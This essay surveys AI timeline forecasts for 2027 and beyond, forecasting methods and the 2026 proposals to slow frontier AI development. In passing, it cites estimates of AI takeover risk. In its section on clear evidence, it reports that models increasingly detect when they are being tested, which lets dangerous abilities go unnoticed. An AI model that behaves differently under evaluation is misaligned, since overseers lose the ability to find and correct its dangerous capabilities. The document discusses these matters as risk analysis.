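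*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives several reasons for moving back towards earlier dates. Some of the reasons came from data. METR's new tasks and newly tested models led Kokotajlo to estimate that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also made more of a judgement call, cutting the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If each doubling takes four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

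In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier and said it was somewhat more confident after improving its model and evidence. Less than three months later, Lifland moved his median forecast for a SAR from about 2030 to 2027.

A modest change in a forecaster's beliefs can cause a large change in their median. Someone who gives a SAR a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030 has a median of 2030. Raising the first figure by 15 percentage points, to 50%, moves the median three years earlier.

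A forecaster's record can also show whether they change their estimates too much. If *p* is the probability they give an event, *p*(1 − *p*) measures their uncertainty, which is largest at 50%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the squared changes in *p* should, on average, add up to the fall in *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose someone goes from 50% to 20% and then to 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.25, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Surprising news could explain one such history, but a forecaster who often moves this way without becoming more certain is probably overreacting.

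Medians alone aren't enough to run this test on the project, but a return to roughly the original date after two years is the kind of pattern the test would flag. The reasons for the moves also suggest that the method is unstable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the December dates for fully automated coding were three to five years later than in the previous model, in significant part because the team expected less early speed-up from AI. In November, the team moved the dates earlier, mainly because of evidence that the early speed-up was large. Changes in the estimate of one uncertain quantity therefore did much to move the forecast in both directions.

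The team has explained its changes openly and has been willing to move its dates in either direction, which is good practice. But small differences in a poorly measured quantity can shift its model's dates by years, so another change of a year or two in 2027 would not be surprising. This instability is a reason for wide uncertainty around the team's dates, but it isn't evidence that the true date is later.

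### Who else thinks 2027 could bring very fast progress?

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, agrees that very fast progress is possible but gives it lower odds. Speaking for himself, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk that AI would take control from humanity in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

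*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that two things changed Christiano's mind within about two months: how well AI systems did at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and evidence from METR and Anthropic that progress had roughly doubled in speed despite diminishing returns. Christiano also said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress.

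Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply the probability of a takeover, so any figure is someone's subjective opinion. The AI Futures Project uses a model, but that does not necessarily make its figures more reliable than his, because the model's results depend heavily on assumptions nobody has measured well.

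Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Assuming no slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting to METR's study by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

These three positions are closer than they seem. Christiano's one in three is just below the AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028, and Mowshowitz and the project are on opposite sides of 50% but not far apart.

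In Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The outcome may not settle which of them had the better judgement. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, no explosion before 2029 would favour Erdil's view by 1.6 to 1 (80% compared with 50%). Someone who had trusted them equally should then be about 62% confident in Erdil's view over Kokotajlo's. An explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1. Evidence about their reasons could be more informative, and it will arrive sooner.

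### Why do others expect slower change?

Naam expects slower change because he thinks benchmarks increasingly overstate what AI can do in real research. He also cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam notes that their analysis does not establish how much of the acceleration came from AI.

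In May, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responded to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. He argued that the techniques behind that result probably work best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can formally check the answer. He also suspected that much of the recent improvement came from added tools, such as programs that run and verify code, rather than from better language models. He thought few exponential trends last, and compared people who extrapolate this one to parents who expect a baby to keep doubling its weight every four months.

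The comparison is a fair warning about the distant future, but Marcus gave no date for a slowdown. METR's figure for the best public models has since risen from about 16 hours to about 40. That doesn't refute him, but it shows that the general argument is little help in forecasting any particular year. We know roughly when babies stop doubling their weight because we have seen many of them grow up, and we have no such record for AI.

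Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that learning to predict text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works, or how to plan by predicting the effects of its actions. Even if he is right, human-level AI could arrive sooner than he expects if language models speed up the search for a method that works.

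Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automation will lead to a sudden change. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they objected to treating AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In September 2026, Narayanan applied the argument to AI research. He distinguished between delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. People often conflate these steps, but evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

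Narayanan's main example is software. He says many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If researchers everywhere use similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike, which could slow science further.

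### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to judgement?

Christiano's case depends partly on how similar AI research is to mathematics. He argues that AI's advances in mathematics during October surpassed those of the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning had a similar month. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. But companies are putting much more money and effort into automating it.

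AI also gets far less practice at choosing large experiments than at mathematics, because a single experiment may cost millions of dollars.

However, the first judgement that matters may be the fairly narrow one of whether AI can automate AI research. Kokotajlo accepts that current models have serious weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn something, but he expects these weaknesses to disappear quickly once AI has automated AI research. Patel has similarly argued for the past year and a half that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still expects superintelligence by 2030. A long list of jobs that AI can't do is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion unless AI research is on the list.

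The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. In the typical future that passes the AI Futures Project's first filter, AI in September 2026 already has the research taste of a median researcher. But when models designed tests for METR's November update, METR found none of them useful. Although designing tests is only one part of research, this is a reason to doubt that AI's taste is as good as it is in the filtered futures.

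If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will choose research directions better than the best people by the end of 2027, so METR should find many of the AI's designs useful well before then. If Marcus and LeCun are right, models should keep improving at code and proofs next year but improve much less at open-ended work. Marcus guessed in May that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that AI can complete. A 2027 model that completed most of those jobs would be strong evidence against his view.

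Erdil doesn't fit neatly on either side. He makes ambitious predictions about general ability, expecting that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He disagrees with Kokotajlo mostly about whether advances in AI research will speed up further advances.

### Does the speed-up compound?

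Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The forecast depends heavily on that condition. The AI Futures Project's figures put the speed-up at 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the increase over the old pace went from 0.2 to 0.7. If we extend this by adding 0.5 every six months, we get a much smaller speed-up than if we multiply the increase by 3.5 every six months.

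| Pace compared with the old rate | May 2026 | November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The increase grows by the same amount | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| The increase grows by the same factor | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 9.6 |

Two data points aren't enough to tell which row is right, and errors in those points matter as much as the choice of curve. If the true figures were 1.3 and 1.5, both well within the uncertainty in METR's estimates, the pace in November 2027 would be 1.9 on the first assumption and only 2.4 on the second.

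Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect the feedback to continue for long. For software alone to drive an explosion, AI systems would have to make many successive tenfold improvements in how efficiently they use roughly the same computing power and data. He gives such an explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot once AI has fully automated research, though he is less certain of this than that the automation will happen.

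Other sceptics doubt that software feedback explains even the present speed-up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) cites David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, among those who questioned METR's study. The critics objected that Anthropic's redactions leave too little evidence to examine, and that its spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

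If AI's contribution is compounding, it will at least double again in 2027, and progress will speed up even at companies whose computing power grows no faster than before. If the sceptics are right, the pace will follow spending and should level off or fall if investment growth slows. A surge in both spending and progress would leave the dispute largely unresolved.

### Will people remain a bottleneck?

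The AI Futures Project and Narayanan draw different conclusions from the same Anthropic chart. It shows that the share of the company's AI research work that Claude leads under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The AI Futures Project extends the chart's levels of automation and gets a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in late 2027. Narayanan expects the share to approach 100% without any sudden change, because people will do the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

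A rough calculation suggests that the share will pass 95% around March 2027 if it follows an S-shaped curve from 1% in February through 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. But even a share of 95% would not settle the dispute, because Claude would still be working under supervision. The share of work that AI does with full autonomy matters more, and it was zero in September. Narayanan thinks that even complete automation of tasks would leave people essential to the overall process, whereas a SAR by definition does everything that people contribute to research.

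OpenAI's figures for real research tasks offer another test. By the earlier rough calculation, its agents had a 50% time horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. A system that replaces human researchers would presumably succeed at least half the time on tasks that take a person a month, or about 170 hours. To reach 170 hours by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double about every 2.2 months.

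At that rate it would be about 14 hours in April 2027, and at the recent rate about 5 hours. The lower figure would fit Naam's view better, but it would not rule out a SAR in 2027, because most of the growth in an intelligence explosion would come near the end. A figure near 14 hours would be hard to reconcile with his claim that real work is falling further behind the forecasts, unless researchers had started giving agents easier tasks.

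## How can one judge and act without alarmism or complacency?

The prediction about OpenAI's agents in April 2027 is useful because it specifies a measure, a date and the result each side should expect. The vaguer claim that AI will keep improving quickly includes none of these, so no result can show that it was wrong.

### How to write a useful forecast

Suppose someone wants to forecast the 50% time horizon of the best public model at the end of 2027. METR's November 2026 figure was about 40 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 530 hours. It will reach about 150 hours if growth slows to one doubling every seven months, and about 1,600 if it speeds up to one every 2.5 months. The forecaster might therefore give an 80% chance that the horizon will be between 150 and 1,600 hours on 31 December 2027, with a median of 530. They should also decide now how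 to score the forecast if METR changes its tasks again or can't measure horizons that long, a problem that Cotra's January forecast ran into.

Forecasts should start from the steady trend, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than simple rules such as extending it. Anyone who expects a departure from it should be able to name a cause and say when it will take effect. Others can check a reason such as "growth will slow in 2028 because companies won't be able to pay for larger data centres", but not "exponentials never last" or a feeling that the latest model is different.

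It also helps to decide in advance what would change one's mind. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, describes a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken before. He concluded that most confident talk about distant dates isn't based on any model of progress. The silence is weak evidence for that, since people don't like to risk looking foolish in public, but the question is worth answering in private. People who expect an intelligence explosion can ask themselves what AI must achieve, at a minimum, by the end of 2027 for them to keep their view.

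Forecasters should also look at several measures, such as METR's time horizon, Epoch's index and OpenAI's success rates. A fault in one is unlikely to affect the others in the same way, so a change that appears in all of them is probably real. In late 2026 the clearest sign of a recent acceleration came from Anthropic's internal index, so forecasters should take the acceleration seriously without treating it as settled.

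Finally, forecasters should track how accurate their predictions are. Nobody can show that they are calibrated about AGI itself, because it will arrive at most once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones due in six to 24 months, with more weight given to the forecasts of people who do well. These tournaments would identify good short-term forecasters, but so far we have learned little from one-year accuracy about who is right about the longer term.

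### What forecasting tournaments show

The best evidence on which habits improve forecasting accuracy comes from tournaments that the research arm of the American intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and the group with the best Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, won. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year with volunteer forecasters from around the world.

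*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reviews what made forecasts more accurate. The more accurate volunteers knew more about politics, reasoned better with numbers and were more open to evidence against their own views. In all four years, people who worked in online teams of 10 to 15 did better than people who worked alone. The project also combined many people's forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to those from people with good records.

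Training also helped. The project taught people to start with how often similar things had happened before, consider more than one set of similar cases, average the predictions of polls, models and experts, and watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of this training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, a modest gain for so little training. Someone who would have scored 0.20 would score about 0.18 to 0.19. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports that in a later tournament, about half an hour of training raised accuracy by 0.56 standard deviations compared with reading popular articles about forecasting.

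Mellers and her colleagues found that more than half of the improvement from training, from teamwork and from grouping the best forecasters together came from less noise, meaning less random scatter in people's answers. They had expected training to work by reducing biases. Suppose the right probability for a series of events is 50%, but someone's answers are typically 20 percentage points too high or too low, depending on what they happened to read that day. The scatter adds 0.2², or 0.04, to their average Brier score. If four such people err independently, the average of their answers typically misses by 10 points, which adds only 0.01. Opinion about AI in 2025 and 2026 swung far more than the measurements did, so forecasters would probably gain a lot from averaging their forecasts and reacting less to each release.

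Averaging can also leave a forecast too close to 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had all three would reach odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The average of the three forecasts is only 70%. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by moving the average of independent forecasters further from 50%. It didn't do this for its teams of superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew. People who forecast AI mostly read the same METR reports and company announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

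These habits are much less well tested on rare and distant events, which matter most for AI policy. Mellers and colleagues note that history happens only once, and forecasters may have few past cases that resemble the one in question. They also warn that pushing forecasts towards the extremes can be harmful where a few huge events cause most of the damage, because the historical record may look calm until one of them occurs. A good score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting such events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to disasters that really have a 3% chance understates the danger threefold, but this error worsens their average Brier score by only 0.0004.

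### How far should one report change a belief?

In an example with invented numbers, a person thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research already has a strong feedback loop, then reads a report that it does. Such a report would appear 60% of the time if the loop exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

Out of 100 possible situations, 20 have the loop and 80 don't. The report appears in 12 of the situations with the loop and 8 of those without it, for a total of 20. Since 12 of the 20 situations with a report have the loop, the person should now be 60% confident that the loop exists.

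If outsiders can't check the evidence, a mistaken report is more likely to get through, and a real loop is less likely to be correctly reported. The person might then put the chance of seeing the report at 45% if the loop exists and 20% if it doesn't.

| Out of 100 situations | Strong loop | No strong loop | Belief in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After a report that others can check | 12 | 8 | 60% |
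| After a report that nobody can check | 9 | 16 | 36% |

How far a report should shift someone's estimate depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 6 for a report open to inspection and 2.25 for one that can't be checked. Someone who treats the uncheckable report as if it were open to inspection therefore ends up much too confident, but dismissing it because of the redactions and staying at 20% is also wrong.

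The starting belief also matters. With the same ratio of 6, a belief of 4% rose only to 20% in the earlier AI Futures Project example. If two people disagree after reading the same report, they can compare their starting beliefs and their likelihoods to find where they differ.

People easily mistake repetition for new evidence. If a newspaper covers the uncheckable report and our reader counts the article as a second, independent report, the reader's belief rises from 36% to 56% without any new evidence. The absence of a report is also evidence. Given the figures for the checkable report, a careful search that finds no loop should lower the belief from 20% to 10%. People who would worry more after one result should be ready to worry less after the opposite one.

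The likelihoods are guesses, so a reader who wants a particular answer can pick ones that produce it. Writing them down before the report comes out makes that harder.

### When is preparation worth its cost?

The best action depends on what each option costs and how much harm it prevents, as well as on whether the probability is 36% or 60%. Suppose that fast AI progress would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared country. Cheap preparation, such as hiring people to test models and giving hospitals backup systems, costs 2 units and reduces the harm by 30%. A drastic, irreversible measure costs 40 units and reduces the harm by 80%.

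The expected loss is the cost of the measure plus the chance of fast progress times the harm that would remain. If that chance is 20%, cheap preparation has an expected loss of 2 + 0.2 × 70 = 16 units.

| Chance of fast progress | Harm if unprepared | Do nothing | Cheap preparation | Drastic measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | **16** | 44 |
| 36% | 100 | 36 | **27** | 47 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | **44** | 52 |
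| 80% | 100 | 80 | 58 | **56** |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 142 | **80** |

Cheap preparation is worth doing once the chance of harm exceeds about 7%. It is also the best choice at 20%, 36% and 60%, so people who disagree about the report they can't check should still choose it. The drastic measure becomes the best choice if the chance exceeds 76%, or if the chance stays at 20% but the harm is ten times as large.

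People distrust this kind of argument because, as the last row shows, anyone can justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster. A fair calculation must therefore include the disasters that the measure itself might cause, for example by letting a hostile country get ahead. If the drastic measure carried a 10% chance of causing another 1,000-unit disaster, its expected loss would rise from 80 to 180, and preparation would again be the best option.

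In the last row, the country could also wait, making small preparations now and taking the drastic measure only if clear evidence of fast progress appears. If that evidence always comes in time, the expected loss is 2 + 0.2 × (40 + 200), or 50 units, which is less than the expected loss from acting at once. If it always comes too late, the expected loss is 142 units. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance that the evidence comes too late is more than about a third.

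In thezvi, Mowshowitz proposes a test for plans. A plan is bad if it needs more time than rapid AI progress in 2027 would allow, or if it assumes that this progress will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A regulator that will first review its rules in 2031 fails the test, and so does a student who drops out of university because they expect degrees to be worthless soon.

### Will clear evidence come in time?

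In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much tends to depend on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, and when traffic and pollution became obvious, people had already built whole cities around driving.

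Late control sometimes works, but it can take decades. Countries removed lead from petrol long after cars had come to depend on it. Doctors had warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling it only in 2021, so the example hardly refutes Collingridge. He advised favouring choices that people can reverse. In AI, this is a reason for extra care before releasing a model's files to the public, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

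The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a sudden leap in capability could make it impossible to reduce the harm. Tests before release could miss a dangerous ability, because models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested.

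Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to using calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. The comparison is only partly fair, because the evidence against tobacco was already strong at that time. The evidence on the worst risks from AI is thin, so people can ask for more of it in good faith. Casper and colleagues want the first rules to help people identify and study the risks. Requiring companies to report figures such as their spending on experiments would cost little, and a government could easily repeal the rule.

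Yudkowsky doubts that any evidence will be clear enough. He cites an experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. He thinks people were waiting for a sign that they wouldn't look foolish, rather than for better evidence of a fire. A fire alarm gives that sign, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. He claims that there will be no such alarm for AGI, since people will be able to explain away every warning until the end.

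Events in 2026 count against part of this claim. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. John Schulman signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A fire alarm also works by establishing common knowledge. It has become much safer to say in public that AI may soon be dangerous, but the signatories didn't agree on what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic in a crisis. Yudkowsky was probably wrong that fear of looking foolish would keep people quiet,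 but right that they would keep disagreeing about how close the danger is.

His argument supports early preparation better than it supports drastic action. If no sign can ever be decisive, waiting for one is a mistake, but the lack of a sign doesn't show that the danger is near. He makes a similar distinction when he says that if astronomers saw aliens who would land in 30 years, people should start thinking about it today, even if most of the work came later.

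### What do false alarms cost?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity, and people still bring up GPT-2 to dismiss newer warnings.

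The delay itself had little downside. OpenAI called it an experiment and reversed it after nine months, when the harm didn't appear. Precautions with small downsides can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. With the numbers in the table, a precaution that sacrifices 2 units to prevent a loss of 30 is justified if at least one alarm in 15 is real.

That calculation leaves out the trust lost to false alarms. If people grow so weary that only half of them act on a real alarm, the precaution prevents 15 units instead of 30, and about one alarm in seven or eight has to be real to justify the precaution. People who give warnings can limit this loss of trust by stating a probability. If each warning gives a 10% chance of harm, nine out of ten should come to nothing. But headlines often leave the probability out, so a careful warning can still damage its author's credibility.

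### Building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should respond to uncertainty by making society more resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover. They favour measures that help whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and would put many defences outside the models. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and quick repair of software flaws protects against human hackers as well as AI. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because society would then depend on those companies never failing and would be unprepared if someone else built a similar system.

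This approach works best against harms that come as many moderate incidents, such as online fraud, because people can learn from each one, and worst against a disaster that leaves no chance to learn. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, many defences will also take too long to build. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such a sudden change is unlikely, because organisations will keep people in control of important systems while they learn how far to trust AI.

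The disagreement affects how much to rely on resilience more than whether to build it. Repairing software and preparing hospitals are worthwhile on either view, and both count as "cheap preparation". Someone who expects very fast progress should also take other measures.

### Commitments that depend on a measurement

AI companies and governments can also agree now on what they will do if a particular danger appears. A company might promise not to release a model that can help an untrained person make a biological weapon until safeguards against that use are in place. People who disagree about when the danger will come can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little until a test shows that a model has the ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary.

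Many of these commitments are vague and give little justification for their thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts this but thinks mature methods for judging the risks could take decades to develop. He compares the commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. He thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

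A serious problem with Karnofsky's approach is that a company free to revise its promises can weaken them just before they become inconvenient. The company usually does the measuring too, and METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much its research had sped up. Frequent revision is therefore a good sign only if outsiders can see the measurements and the reasons for each change.

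Thresholds must also leave time to act. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months, the ability will grow about 3.2-fold in the meantime. The company would have to start building the safeguard when the ability is less than a third of the level that requires it, and earlier still if the measurement is noisy.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

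In 2026 several AI companies went further and proposed slowing development itself. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing it (Channels TV, *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, 2026). By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then set out a plan in two essays, the second on 30 November.

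Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles that he wants in American law.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, not only when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
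- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be.

Anthropic has also taken steps of its own, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. On the same day, the heads of OpenAI proposed adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

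Anthropic's own steps are small. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a six-week delay would leave the company's best time horizon just under a quarter shorter than without the delay. The real effect will be smaller because smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If a company finishes a frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait could lengthen each round of the feedback loop by about 15%, and a 90-day wait could almost double it. These figures are also upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

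How a company uses a pause probably matters more. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. A pause used only to plan a larger training run would achieve much less.

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals won't. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped biologists keep DNA research from getting ahead of safety, with Boeing, which hid the limits of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI companies are commercial rivals, so Boeing may be the closer comparison. Their governments are rivals too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that, after the first essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold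 back Chinese AI. Competition law might also forbid American companies from agreeing to slow down together. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

Amodei wants a law that binds every American company because it would deal with domestic rivals and the legal problem, but it wouldn't bind China. He replies that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as controls on chip exports, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument supports a short delay much better than a long one. A longer slowdown would need an international agreement that each side could verify, and Anthropic thinks this would be harder than nuclear arms control because training is easier to hide than a missile silo. A country would struggle to hide the largest data centres but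 could still conceal research into better algorithms.

Some people also suspect Anthropic's motives. Industry rivals and White House officials have accused it of using safety to slow its competitors, and the second essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Rules that apply only to frontier companies could help those companies if investors or customers took being covered as proof of quality. But the rules would restrict Anthropic at least as much as any other company, and its delay gives rivals a chance to catch up. Amodei's motives don't affect whether the proposals would reduce risk.

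Others think the proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is still racing to build superintelligence while it sets an example. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause because authoritarian states might build such systems first, AI could bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

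People would lose far more from a permanent ban than from a 90-day wait if the danger turned out to be small, so a ban needs a stronger case. Its supporters can argue that the harm might be vast and that proof might come only after people had lost control, in which case waiting for better evidence would be riskier. Their argument is much weaker if other countries would ignore the ban, because the country that adopted it would then bear most of the losses and prevent little of the harm.
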